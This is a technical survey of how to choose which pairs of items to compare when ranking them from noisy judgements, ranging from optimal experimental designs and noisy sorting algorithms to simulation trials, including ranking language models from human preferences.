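If an optimal design connects all the items with the fewest possible pairs, those pairs form a path through the items in order of strength. Suppose instead that the design compares one item, A, with three others. At least two of the three must be on the same side of A, say weaker, with B closer to A and C farther away. C is closer to B than to A, so comparing B with C gives at least as much information as comparing A with C. The design estimates the gap between B and C indirectly, through A, and a direct estimate would be better. Adding the pair B–C therefore improves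 the design, so it wasn't optimal. The same argument applies to any two partners on the same side of an item, so each item can have at most one stronger partner and one weaker partner, and only the path in order of strength connects all the items this way.

Each neighbouring pair on the path gets the same share, even if some pairs are much more lopsided than others. The determinant is the product of the shares times a factor that doesn't depend on them, and a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. With 300 answers and four widely spaced items, the best plan is to ask about each of three pairs 100 times and never ask about the other three, so 297 of the 300 questions are repeats.

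For evenly spaced items, the path becomes optimal at a gap of 1.06, whatever the length of the list. With smaller gaps, some new pairs are worth asking, but the most distant pair is not necessarily the best. In a long chain with gaps of 0.5 and one unit of answers on each neighbouring pair, adding a unit on two items three places apart multiplies the determinant by 2.90, compared with 2.67 for items two places apart and 2 for a repeat. At seven places apart, a new pair is worse than a repeat because its outcome is too predictable.

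Exact solutions between these extremes took longer to find. Kahle and colleagues used polynomial inequalities to describe the regions of scores in which each type of four-item design is optimal. Röttger and colleagues then found a simpler test, which multiplies each pair's λ by the variance of its estimated difference, scaled to a budget of one answer. A design for n items is D-optimal exactly when this product equals n − 1 for every pair in the design and is at most n − 1 for every other pair. If the best design uses every pair, the test determines all the variances, and inverting a matrix gives each pair's share of the budget. Röttger and colleagues used this to derive formulas for five items, which earlier methods could not produce in reasonable time. They also prove that such formulas exist whenever, for every loop of four or more pairs in the design, the design includes a pair joining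 two items that are not neighbours in the loop. They conjecture that every D-optimal design has this property.

### When every answer is equally precise

The preference for repeats depends on the assumption that lopsided pairs are uninformative. Suppose instead that each comparison measures a difference, such as the difference in yield between two varieties of wheat in neighbouring plots, with the same error variance for every pair. *Using graphs to find the best block designs* (Bailey and Cameron, 2011) explains how to find the variances by treating the design as an electrical circuit. If each comparison is replaced with a one-ohm resistor joining the two items compared, the variance of the estimated difference between any two items is proportional to the electrical resistance between them.

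After one comparison each of A–B and B–C, the circuit from A to C is two 1-ohm wires in series, with a resistance of 2 ohms. Comparing A with C adds a 1-ohm wire in parallel, which lowers the resistance to 1/(1/2 + 1) = 2/3 ohm. Repeating A–B instead adds a second wire between A and B, which halves the resistance between them and lowers the total only to 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 ohms.

| Next comparison | Variance of A–B | Variance of B–C | Variance of A–C | Average |
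|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4/3 |
| Repeat A–B | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 | 1 |
| New pair A–C | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Asking the new pair reduces the average variance and the largest variance more than repeating A and B does, and it also increases the determinant more, tripling it. Repeating A and B is better only for someone who mainly cares about the difference between those two.

On longer lists, the goal of equal precision is also a reason to avoid early repeats. Bailey and Cameron cite a theorem that, once there are enough comparisons, the numbers of times a D-optimal design compares an item with each of the others differ by at most one. The design therefore repeats a pair only after both items have been compared with all the others. In every known example, this holds as soon as there are just enough comparisons to connect the items.

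Avoiding repeats does not guarantee a good design, however. Bailey and Cameron examine designs with eight items and twelve comparisons in which each item appears three times. The best two contain no repeats, but another design without repeats ranks only eighth on average variance, behind at least three designs that repeat a pair. It is weak because removing one or two comparisons would split the items into two unconnected groups.

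### Why the two models disagree

The resistance rule also holds at least approximately for Bradley–Terry scores, but the wires no longer have equal resistance. A wire's conductance, the reciprocal of its resistance, is the number of comparisons of that pair times λ. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove this for a growing number of items in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, provided the comparisons connect the items well enough and the scores stay within a bounded range. Earlier, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) found in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that, with many repeats of each pair in a fixed set, the relative error of the best estimates scales with the square root of the resistance.

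If A, B and C are evenly matched, all the wires have the same conductance, and Bradley–Terry leads to the same choice as the equal-precision model. As the items move apart, the conductance of the wire from A to C falls relative to the other two. When the gap between neighbouring items reaches 1.06, that wire has half the conductance of a neighbouring wire, and adding it increases the determinant no more than repeating a neighbouring pair would. The models differ because the equal-precision model treats a measurement as equally informative whatever the size of the difference, while Bradley–Terry uses only which item wins, which is almost certain in advance when the difference is large.

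The resistance rule also shows that the 74% threshold depends on how accuracy is measured. If the questioner has the same evidence as before but wants the lowest average variance across the three differences, then with equal gaps the new pair is the better choice until λAC falls to a quarter of λAB. This happens at a gap of 1.66, where the stronger of two neighbours wins 84% of the time. If only the difference between A and C matters, the new pair remains better up to a gap of 2.01, or 88%. The determinant favours repeats sooner because halving the variance of a difference shrinks the region of uncertainty by the same factor however precise that difference already was. A questioner who cares mostly about the worst-known differences should therefore start repeating neighbours at a larger gap than under D-optimality.

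The choice between repeating a pair and asking a new one matters less on a long list with many comparisons. Han and colleagues show that the resistance between two items is close to the sum of the reciprocals of their numbers of comparisons, provided that the comparisons have equal weight, connect the items well and never repeat a pair. If each item has had 20 comparisons, the resistance is roughly 0.100 for two items that have not been compared with each other and 0.095 for two that have. The benefit of another answer depends on this resistance and on λ, so a repeat is worth about 5% less than an equally close new pair. With that much data, it is more important for a pair to be closely matched than to be new.

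### Choosing a design without knowing the scores

All these designs depend on the scores, which the experiment is meant to estimate. A wrong guess about the order can make a design much less efficient. Suppose three items are two points apart and the questioner mistakes the best one, A, for the middle one, and so divides the budget between A–B and A–C. That design has an efficiency of 41%, so it needs about two and a half times as many answers as the right path. A wrong guess about distances matters less if the order is right. The path design still has an efficiency of 87% when the three items are in fact equal.

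To avoid guessing the scores, Graßhoff and Schwabe propose maximin efficient designs, which maximise the lowest efficiency that could occur under any scores. If nothing distinguishes the items in advance, symmetry leads to an equal split across all pairs. With n items, the efficiency of an equal split never falls below 2/n, which is two thirds for three items. This guarantee weakens as the list grows because an equal split puts more of the budget on distant pairs. In the worst case, it needs twice as many answers as the best design for four items and five times as many for ten.

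The worst case requires very large gaps, and real items may be much closer. Röttger and colleagues calculated the efficiency of past schedules in the Indian Premier League, a cricket competition, from 633 matches between 13 teams. By their estimated scores, the strongest team would beat the weakest only about 80% of the time. An equal split across all pairs would have had an efficiency of 98.8%, compared with 77.5% for the matches actually played. The league didn't choose its schedule to measure playing strength, but the example shows that a haphazard set of pairs can lose far more efficiency than an equal split does.

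Equal splits did much worse in simulations with more widely spread scores. Röttger and colleagues drew scores for six items from a normal distribution and had the judge pick the best of three items at a time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, an equal split over the 20 possible sets of three had an average efficiency of 99%. With a standard deviation of 2, the average was 54%, and the best design used only about six of the sets. These figures don't apply exactly to pairs, but the pattern is the same.

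A pilot round can show which of these situations applies. The questioner divides part of the budget equally among the pairs, estimates the scores, and then calculates the best division of the rest, for example with the algorithm in Torsney's *Estimation and optimal designing under latent variable models for paired comparisons studies* (2010). With 20 answers on each of three pairs and true gaps of 2, the standard error of the estimated gap between neighbours is about 0.65, so the estimate would usually be above the threshold of 1.06. Mistakes are most likely when the true gap is close to the threshold, but they also matter least there.

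Adaptive updating revises the plan after every answer or batch of answers. For each pair, the questioner multiplies the estimated λ by the current variance of the estimated difference, then asks about the pair with the highest product, because that pair increases the determinant most, whether it is a repeat or new. With very few answers, however, finite estimates may not exist. If A has beaten B and B has beaten C, no finite Bradley–Terry scores fit best, because larger gaps always make those answers more probable. Han and colleagues cite a 1957 result by Ford that finite estimates exist only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. In the example, the only single answer that could complete such a chain is a win for C over A, which is a new pair.

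Bayesian design avoids this problem by starting with a probability distribution over the scores, which keeps the estimates finite and lets earlier results inform the first pairings. *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design* applies this approach to tournament schedules, where methods that use prior information often have little formal basis. If the starting distribution puts the items close together, the design favours new pairs at first and shifts to repeating pairs of neighbours only if the answers show large gaps.

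## Many items: sorting and ranking algorithms with proved guarantees

Optimal designs divide a fixed number of questions among pairs to measure scores precisely. The algorithms in this section usually aim to put a whole list in the right order. The questioner sets an acceptable chance of error and keeps asking until the answers meet that standard, so the number of questions depends on the answers. Unless noted otherwise, each repeat has a fresh chance of error, and it makes no difference whether the same judge or another one answers it.

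### One pair, asked until its order is nearly certain

Most of these algorithms rely on the test of a single pair from the opening section, which repeats the pair until one item has a large enough lead over the other. Under the constant-error model, a lead of k answers gives odds of p/(1−p) to the power k. To keep the chance of error below δ, the questioner therefore needs a lead of

k = log((1−δ)/δ) / log(p/(1−p)), rounded up.

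Each answer moves the lead towards the better item by 2p − 1 on average. Gu and Xu use this to prove that the test takes at most k/(2p−1) questions on average.

With p = 0.8 and a 1% chance of error, the formula gives 3.3, which rounds up to the lead of four in the earlier example. A lead of four lowers the chance of error to 1 in 257. The test ends after the minimum of four answers 41% of the time. Someone who fixed the number of repeats in advance and took the majority would need 13 to get the chance of error below 1%.

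| Chance of a correct answer | Lead needed for 99% certainty | Average questions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 3.75 |
| 80% | 4 | 6.7 |
| 70% | 6 | 15 |
| 60% | 12 | 60 |
| 55% | 23 | 230 |
| 51% | 115 | 5,750 |

When the probability that one item is preferred to the other is near 50%, the number of questions needed to order the pair grows with the inverse square of the distance from 50%, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the number. Close pairs therefore take up most of the questions whenever some pairs are harder to judge than others.

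### Finding a place for one new item

Suppose the questioner has a sorted list and wants to insert a new item, X. If answers were always correct, they could compare X with the middle item, discard half the list and repeat with the other half. With noisy answers, one early mistake would leave X permanently in the wrong half.

Noisy binary search avoids this by never discarding a possible place for X. It gives each place a probability and compares X with the item that comes closest to splitting the total probability in half. After each answer, it multiplies the probabilities on the side the answer indicates by p and those on the other side by 1 − p, then rescales them to sum to 1. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes an early version by Horstein for sending a number over an unreliable line when the sender could see what had arrived.

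A list of seven items has eight places for X. Suppose all eight start out equally likely and p is 0.8. X beats the fourth item, loses to the second and beats the third. The place between the second and third items now has a probability of 50%, whereas the search would be over if answers were always correct. The best fourth question is a repeat of X against one of those two items, because any other comparison would split the probability less evenly. If every answer is correct, it takes seven more questions, all of them repeats against the same two items, to make the place 99% certain.

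Finding X's place takes a larger share of the questions on a longer list. An answer at p = 0.8 carries at most 0.278 bits, so each doubling of the list adds about 3.6 questions. The number of questions needed to confirm the place doesn't grow with the list, because X still has only two neighbours. Gu and Xu's formula for long lists gives about 36 questions to find X's place among 1,023 items and 11 to confirm it, with a 1% chance of error.

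The probability rarely splits exactly in half at an item. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) handles this by asking about the item nearest the halfway point but updating as if the split had been exact. That leaves a small set of candidate places, which a slower search then resolves. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) repeats the same comparison for a whole block of questions, even if another comparison has become more informative. This keeps the number of dividing items small, which the proof requires because it treats each one separately. A repeat in an algorithm with a proved guarantee is therefore not always the best next question.

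Such proofs are easy to get wrong. Dereniowski and colleagues point out that Ben-Or and Hassidim, in a 2008 analysis, selected a group of answers by where in the list the questions fell and treated those answers as independent. The selected answers are not independent, because where a question falls depends on the earlier answers.

### Sorting the whole list

If the questioner makes each comparison only once, a single wrong answer can leave many pairs in the wrong order. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) calculates how many for quicksort, which compares every item with a randomly chosen pivot and then sorts the items on each side in the same way. A wrong answer puts an item on the wrong side. If that is the only mistake, the number of misordered pairs equals the difference between the true ranks of the item and the pivot. By the paper's formula, one wrong answer in a list of 100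 items misorders about 14 pairs on average.

The obvious remedy is to repeat each comparison until its result is nearly certain. An ordinary sorting method needs about n log₂ n comparisons for n items, or about 10,000 for 1,000 items. Keeping the chance of any mistake below 1% then requires an error rate of at most one in a million per comparison. At p = 0.9, one item must lead the other by seven answers to reach that rate. This takes an average of up to 8.75 questions per comparison, or about 87,000 in total. The number of repeats per comparison grows with log n, so the total grows with n (log n)².

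Gu and Xu prove that far fewer questions are enough. As the list grows, the number needed to make the chance of any mistake vanish approaches

n log₂ n × [ 1/I + 1/((2p−1) log₂(p/(1−p))) ],

where I is the most information one answer can carry, 0.278 bits at p = 0.8 and 0.531 bits at p = 0.9. They give an algorithm that achieves this number and prove that no algorithm can do better. (In their paper, p is the chance of a wrong answer, so 0.9 here corresponds to 0.1 there.)

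The first term covers the comparisons needed to locate the items. An order of n items contains about n log₂ n bits, and each answer supplies at most I of them. The second term covers the comparisons needed to confirm neighbours. Even if the list were already in the right order, checking it would require testing every neighbouring pair directly. Two neighbours have the same true relation to every other item, so under the constant-error model no other comparison gives information about which of them is better. There are n − 1 such pairs, so each test can be allowed a failure probability of only about 1/n.

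| Chance of a correct answer | Locating | Confirming | Total | Share for confirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 34.4 | 8.5 | 43.0 | 20% |
| 80% | 3.60 | 0.83 | 4.43 | 19% |
| 90% | 1.88 | 0.39 | 2.28 | 17% |
| 99% | 1.09 | 0.15 | 1.24 | 12% |

The question counts are multiples of n log₂ n. With a 10% error rate, confirming takes about a sixth of the questions, and its share never exceeds a fifth at any noise level. For 1,000 items at p = 0.9, the formula gives about 23,000 questions, compared with 87,000 for repeating every comparison. The 23,000 is a slight underestimate because the formula leaves out terms that matter less as the list grows.

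Gu and Xu use an easier version of the problem to show that the numbers of locating and confirming questions add up, because an answer rarely helps with both jobs. They divide the true order into groups of about log n consecutive items, and an algorithm only has to put each item in the right group. This still takes almost all of the locating questions, and only comparisons between items from different groups help. The confirming questions compare neighbours, which are nearly always in the same group, so a full sort needs them as well.

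The algorithm first finds each item's approximate position, then confirms its exact position. It sorts a small random sample of the items, which divides the list into short sections, and uses noisy binary search to find a section for each remaining item. These searches can have an error rate of about 1/log n. The algorithm repeats comparisons until the order is almost certain only for neighbours within a section. It then checks the ends of each section for misplaced items and reinserts them. A method that inserts items one at a time must confirm each item's exact position as it inserts it, which means confirming two neighbours per item. That doubles the second term and adds about 17% to the total number of comparisons at p = 0.9.

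The five sixths spent on locating may include repeats of the same pair within a binary search. But under this model the search doesn't need to determine the order of any particular pair with certainty along the way.

### When repeats teach nothing

With persistent errors, repeating a question gives the same answer, so the questioner cannot confirm the order of neighbouring items. Suppose there are 20 items and each answer is correct with probability p = 0.8. Even if the questioner knew which two items hold places 1 and 2, which two hold places 3 and 4, and so on, they would still have to order ten pairs with one relevant answer for each. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and it shrinks towards zero as the list grows.

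Geissmann and colleagues define an item's dislocation as the distance between its position and its true rank. They prove that total dislocation must grow at least in proportion to n, and that no algorithm can reliably keep the largest dislocation below the order of log n. The average item can stay within a fixed distance of its true rank, but a few items will be further away. An item appears to belong k places above its true rank if it wrongly beats most of the k items just above it. The probability of this falls exponentially as k grows, but with n items it will probably happen to one of them for some k of the order of log n.

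Their algorithm, RiffleSort, reaches both limits in time proportional to n log n, as fast as sorting without errors. It starts with a small, roughly sorted list and repeatedly doubles it by inserting a batch of new items. A search finds an approximate place for each new item. Each batch makes the list less accurate, so a second procedure then rearranges items locally. Where Gu and Xu would repeat a comparison, RiffleSort compares the item with several others nearby, and the errors in those comparisons are independent.

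An earlier algorithm by Braverman and Mossel achieved the same accuracy, but Geissmann and colleagues calculated from its analysis that the running time could grow as n to a power of about 110,525/(1−2ε)⁴, where ε is the error rate. At a 10% error rate, that power is about 270,000. *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2018) had already reduced the time to n log n, but only for error rates below 1/16. The 2025 version works up to 1/4 if all pairs have the same error rate. If error rates can differ between pairs and some may be close to zero, the guarantee requires them all to be below 1/11. That is hard for human judges to meet, since they may do little better than chance on close pairs.

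### When error rates are unknown and unequal

So far we have assumed that the questioner knows p, but in practice nobody knows it in advance, and it differs between pairs. The questioner can estimate a pair's win rate from repeats, put a confidence interval around the estimate, and stop repeating the pair once the interval excludes 50%.

*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to items instead of pairs. An item's score is the chance that it beats a randomly chosen opponent. In each round, the algorithm compares every item whose place is still unresolved with a random opponent and updates the item's share of wins. An item drops out once its confidence interval places it clearly in one part of the ranking, such as the top k. The algorithm therefore tests the same item repeatedly but repeats a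 particular pair only by chance. Items near a boundary stay in longest.

The number of comparisons an item needs grows with the inverse square of its distance from the boundary. Suppose we want to find the best of ten items, where one scores 0.70, one scores 0.60 and the other eight score 0.46 each. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the top two items take almost 60% of the comparisons, and the total is about a third of what a non-adaptive plan would need.

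This method has the advantage of assuming almost nothing about how win rates relate to each other. Heckel and colleagues prove that if every win rate stays well away from 0 and 1, knowing that the Bradley–Terry model holds can reduce the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor. But comparing items with random opponents is an inefficient way to separate neighbours in a long ranking. Under the constant-error model, two neighbours have the same win rates against every other item, so their scores differ only because of the comparison between them, and each item has n − 1 possible opponents. With 100 items and p = 0.8, the scores differ by only 0.006. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, note that the number of comparisons in the method's guarantee for a full ranking then grows as n³ log n. Gu and Xu's method needs only a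 multiple of n log n.

Ren and colleagues instead choose which pairs to compare. Their algorithm inserts each new item into a sorted list by searching a tree of ever narrower ranges. At each step, it repeats a comparison until the confidence interval excludes 50% or the number of repeats reaches a cap. If later answers suggest that the item lies outside the current range, the search moves back up the tree. The cap depends on a guess at how far from 50% the item's most even pairing is. If the guess is too large, the attempt will probably end without a decision rather than put the item in the wrong place, and the algorithm tries again with a smaller guess and a higher cap.

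If the win rate in an item's closest pairing is Δ away from 50%, inserting the item takes on the order of (1/Δ²) × (log(n/δ) + log log(1/Δ)) questions. The last term is small and is needed because Δ is not known in advance. Under some conditions, including that more distant items are never harder to tell apart, no algorithm that is reliable for every set of win rates can do better by more than a constant factor. This is true even if the questioner knows that the Bradley–Terry model holds.

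Suppose a list has ten items. Two of them split 52:48 when compared with each other, and the closest contest for each of the other eight is 70:30. The two close items contribute 2/0.02² = 5,000 to the sum of inverse squares, and the other eight contribute 8/0.2² = 200. About 96% of the comparisons therefore go towards ordering two nearly equal items. This may be worthwhile for an election, but it would be a waste for many other purposes. A questioner who accepts either order for pairs closer than 55:45 does not need to settle the 52:48 contest.

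A gentler approach is to allow more errors on pairs that need many questions. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) does this, using a small pilot sample to estimate how many questions each pair will need. For a fixed total chance of error, the plan with the fewest questions gives each pair an error allowance in proportion to the number of questions it would need under equal allowances. If nine pairs need few questions, one needs 100 times as many as each of the others, and the total allowance is 1%, this plan saves about a quarter of the questions compared with equal allowances.

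### When distant items are hard to compare

The hardest pairs to order can be far apart in the overall ranking, because people may judge different pairs by different criteria, such as performance for one pair of cars and interior design for another. Lou, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Active Ranking without Strong Stochastic Transitivity*, give an example with three items. A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80%, but A beats C only 50.1%. An insertion method that compares A with C first could need around a million questions to settle that pair.

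The Probe-Rank algorithm compares unresolved pairs in blocks of questions, starting with the pairs that have had the fewest blocks. Each new block for a pair is more than four times as large as the last. Once A–B and B–C are settled, the order of A and C follows, and the algorithm drops A–C. With a 10% allowed chance of error, the example takes at most about 650 questions if the tests work as intended.

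The number of comparisons needed therefore depends only on how close the neighbours in the true ranking are. But the guarantee includes an extra factor of n, because the questioner doesn't know in advance which items are neighbours and has to try many pairs to find them. Lou and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that no algorithm can avoid this factor in the worst case. If distant pairs are easier to judge, Ren and colleagues' method is better for long lists.

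### Asking about the most doubtful pair

Chen, Chen and Li (2022), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Design for Rank Aggregation*, use all the answers so far to choose each question, whereas the methods above settle pairs or items one by one. They assume Bradley–Terry or a similar model and try to minimise the expected number of misordered pairs plus a penalty c for each question asked.

After each answer, their procedure fits scores to all the data so far. It then finds the set of scores that would be hardest to rule out among those that give a different ranking. If the fitted scores are 2.2, 2 and 0, for example, the hardest alternative swaps the top two. The procedure sets the probability of asking about each pair so that even the hardest alternative is as easy as possible to rule out, which in this case mostly means repeating the comparison of the top two. It also asks a small share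 of its questions about pairs chosen at random. Without these, a few unlucky early answers could make a close pair look settled, and the procedure might not return to it for a long time.

One of their stopping rules ends the questioning when, for every pair, the best-fitting scores with one order make the answers a little more than 1/c times as probable as the best-fitting scores with the other order. Here c is the loss from asking one question divided by the loss from misordering one pair, so if c is a thousandth, the ratio has to exceed 1,000. Indirect evidence also counts, so a pair can pass this test even if nobody has compared it.

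*Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) uses a similar idea to find the top k items. The result depends only on pairs with one item inside the top k and one outside, and the algorithm concentrates on ruling out mistakes in the pairs that are easiest to get wrong. It may still ask about other pairs for indirect evidence. Suppose A is slightly better than B and C, which are equally good, and each answer measures a difference with the same precision. By the resistance rule from the previous section, the best way to confirm that A is the winner is to use 42% of the questions on A–B, 42% on A–C and 15% on B–C. Comparing B with C reduces the number of questions needed by about 7%, because evidence about one then also counts towards the other.

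### What the guarantees leave open for small budgets

The theorems of Chen and colleagues and of Goldberger and Rudi are exact only in a limit. Chen and colleagues prove that their procedure approaches the lowest possible cost as the cost per question falls to zero, and Goldberger and Rudi match the theoretical minimum as the allowed chance of error falls to zero. In both limits the number of questions grows without bound, so the share spent finding out which pairs are close becomes negligible. With a small budget, this may take most of the questions. In simulations with three items, Chen and colleagues' rule left an average of 0.217 misordered pairs after 20 questions, compared with 0.226 for random pairs. After 60 questions the figures were 0.075 and 0.114.

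Guarantees that hold for any number of questions have a different weakness: their constants are very cautious. In Heckel and colleagues' algorithm, with ten items and a 10% chance of error, an item whose score is 0.1 above the boundary needs about 19,000 comparisons before it can drop out. With the smaller constants used in their simulations, it needs about 760. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of active ranking with 8 to 256 comparisons in total. Many pairs remained unresolved, and the estimated scores were hardly more accurate than those from counting wins.

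The number of questions available is often too small for any of these guarantees. For ten items and p = 0.8, Gu and Xu's formula gives about 147 questions, more than three for each of the 45 possible pairs, although ten items is far too few for the formula to be accurate. Someone who can ask only 50 questions has to accept a substantial chance of error, and the theorems don't establish whether it is better to cover more pairs or recheck the doubtful ones.

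## Simulations and trials of rules for choosing the next pair

Where theorems don't settle the matter, researchers can try several rules on the same items with the same number of questions. They have run many such trials, mostly with simulated judges so they can check the result against the true order. No one seems to have published a count of how often a rule chose a repeat, or a comparison of the same rule with and without a ban on repeats. The evidence about repeats is therefore indirect and depends on what each rule allows.

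### How the main rules work

The simplest rule picks two items at random each time and repeats a pair only by chance. With 100 items there are 4,950 possible pairs, so 550 random questions include about 30 repeats on average.

Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Just Sort It!*, sort the list repeatedly with quicksort. Quicksort compares each pivot with every other item in its group and then sets the pivot aside, so a single run never asks about a pair twice, even if many answers are wrong. The next run picks new pivots and can ask about the same pairs again. If all answers are correct, every run compares each item with its neighbours in the ranking, but compares two items ten places apart only 18% of the time. Without any explicit rule for repeats, five runs would therefore give five answers for each neighbouring pair and, on average, about one for a pair ten places apart.

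A Swiss tournament, a format from chess, pairs items at random in the first round and pairs items with similar records in later rounds. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, forbid rematches within a tournament but start a new tournament after a fixed number of rounds. With 32 items, a tournament lasts seven rounds, or 112 comparisons, after which a pair can meet again.

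Webb and Picinali also propose a rule called Sort-MST, which gives each item an Elo rating and links all the items using the pairs with the smallest rating differences. On a single scale, these pairs are neighbours in the current ranking, so the comparisons in each round form the path that design theory recommends for widely spaced items. The rule repeats a pair if the two items are still neighbours in the next round.

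Rules based on information gain repeat a pair whenever it offers the largest expected gain. Calculating the gain for every pair can be slow. *Resorting Media Ratings*, which describes a tool for ranking films and books, estimates that a straightforward version would need about half an hour per question for 20 items, because it would simulate ten answers for each of the 190 pairs and take one second to update the scores after each answer. According to *Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology* (2023), ASAP, the method from *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing*, saves time by calculating the gain for only some of the pairs.

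Rules based on the greatest uncertainty are faster, but they define uncertainty in different ways. One picks the pair whose outcome is closest to 50:50. If the two items really are equal, the outcome stays uncertain, so the rule may keep repeating the pair even after a thousand answers. Another picks the items whose scores have the largest standard errors. *Resorting Media Ratings* reports that this rule kept selecting the same items even as their standard errors fell sharply. The paper's tool therefore mixes in random choices. In its published code, only every third question starts from the item with the largest standard error, and the others start from a random item.

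A more careful version looks for pairs whose win probability is poorly known. *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* (Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a rule, called GURO, which multiplies a pair's λ, the Fisher information from one answer, by the standard error of the estimated score difference. The adaptive rule from design theory multiplies λ by the square of that standard error, so GURO favours close pairs more strongly. For example, if the favourite in a pair wins 89% of the time, the design rule prefers that pair to an evenly matched one when the variance of its estimated score difference is more than 2.5 times as large, while GURO requires it to be more than 6.25 times as large. Each repeat lowers the standard error, so GURO eventually chooses a different pair.

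### Trials on scores and rankings

Webb and Picinali simulated six rules on 8, 16 and 32 items, with up to 15 times as many questions as there were pairs. They ran each rule 100 times, fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the answers and compared the results with the true scores and order. Sort-MST gave the most accurate rankings across a range of conditions. Hybrid-MST, a rule based on information gain, generally gave the most accurate scores. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairs. The success of Sort-MST suggests that repeating pairs may help, because the rule compares the same neighbours again unless the ranking changes. But it also chooses closer pairs than random sampling does, and the simulations don't separate the two effects.

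The same difficulty arises with Swiss InfoGain, a rule for collecting human preferences proposed in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025). The rule favours pairs with high estimated Fisher information, which are pairs that look evenly matched. It doesn't calculate information gain, despite its name. It bars duplicate pairs within a round but not between rounds.

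Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos simulated 100 items with normally distributed values and measured the correlation between estimated and true values, averaged over 100 runs, for budgets from 500 to 20,000 comparisons. Swiss InfoGain, which used just under 2,500 comparisons on average, beat the other rules over most of the budget range. The main alternative, Borda–Copeland, compares every pair equally often and counts wins. It needed more than 15,000 comparisons, or about three rounds of all 4,950 pairs, to clearly overtake Swiss InfoGain. Random pairs with Bradley–Terry scores needed more than 17,500 to do the same.

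These savings of 83% and 86% probably overstate what choosing better pairs can save. Swiss InfoGain updates Elo ratings after each round, whereas the random rule fits Bradley–Terry scores at the end, so the rules differ in how they use the answers as well as in which pairs they choose. The published code also fits the Bradley–Terry scores in only 20 small steps, which may stop short of the best fit when there are few answers.

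Maystre and Grossglauser found that repeated sorting did about as well as more complicated methods on three datasets, and much better than random pairs. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos tried a version of it, but it did so poorly that they left it out of their results. They scored items by counting wins, which may also explain the conflict. Unlike a Bradley–Terry fit, a count of wins doesn't allow for the different numbers and strengths of opponents that quicksort gives each item.

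Bergström and colleagues tested GURO on items with known features, such as measurements that a neural network extracts from an image. Their model predicts an item's score from its features, so comparing one pair also provides evidence about similar, uncompared pairs. If the features explain the scores well, comparing a new pair whose items differ in the same way can be as informative as repeating an earlier one.

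In one trial, simulated judges compared 200 chest X-rays by the patient's apparent age. Error was the share of pairs in the wrong order, averaged over 100 runs of 2,000 questions. The BALD rule, which maximises information gain about the model, at first reduced error about as fast as GURO, but levelled off at a higher error. Bergström and colleagues attribute this to BALD avoiding noisy pairs, some of which need several answers before their order is clear.

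The other trials used stored answers from human annotators:

| What annotators judged | Items | Possible pairs | Stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion in images | 100 | 4,950 | 27,730 |
| Negativity of political advertisements | 935 | 436,645 | 9,528 |
| Apparent age in photographs | 6,072 | 18.4 million | 110,349 |

The rules could choose only pairs with a stored answer, and could use each answer only once. Bergström and colleagues measured how often the resulting ranking disagreed with answers they had held back. GURO did at least as well as the alternatives on every dataset. With a model that used only features, BALD's error again levelled off higher than the error from random pairs. This problem was smaller when the model also gave each item its own adjustment to the score.

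Only the image-distortion data had enough answers per pair, between five and six on average, for the rules to repeat pairs often, and the choice of rule had only a modest effect there. In the other two datasets, annotators had seen such a small fraction of the possible pairs that the rules could rarely repeat one. These trials therefore provide good evidence about choosing pairs for human judges, but very little about repeating them.

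### Comparing language models on new prompts

In rankings of language models, "repeat" can have two meanings. A judge sees two models' responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The next judge can compare the same two models on a new prompt, which repeats only the pair of models, or compare the same two responses again.

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* uses the first kind of repeat. A sorting algorithm selects a pair of models, and judges compare them on one prompt after another until there is enough evidence for a winner. The evidence for each model starts at 1. If the bet on a model is 60% and prompts are chosen at random, each win multiplies its evidence by 1.2 and each loss by 0.8. The comparison stops when either model's evidence reaches 20, which keeps the chance of naming the wrong winner below 5%. This takes roughly 150 prompts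 if the better model wins 60% of the time, and about 23 if it wins 75% of the time and the bet is also 75%. If the sorting algorithm selects the same pair again, it reuses the earlier verdict.

The method also chooses the prompts. Another language model reads each prompt and the earlier results, then predicts which of the two models the judge will prefer. The method picks prompts more often if they are likely to give the leading model a clear win, and weights the answers so that this selection doesn't bias the verdict. It needed fewer judgements than random prompts in 57% to 59% of trials, depending on the dataset. Choosing the prompts with the most uncertain outcomes needed fewer judgements than random prompts in only 12% to 38% of trials. Two evenly matched models may need many questions to compare, but a prompt on which judges split evenly does little to show which model is better overall.

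The savings for a full ranking were larger:

| Dataset | Models | Answers used | Agreement with human answers | Agreement using all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| PPE | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

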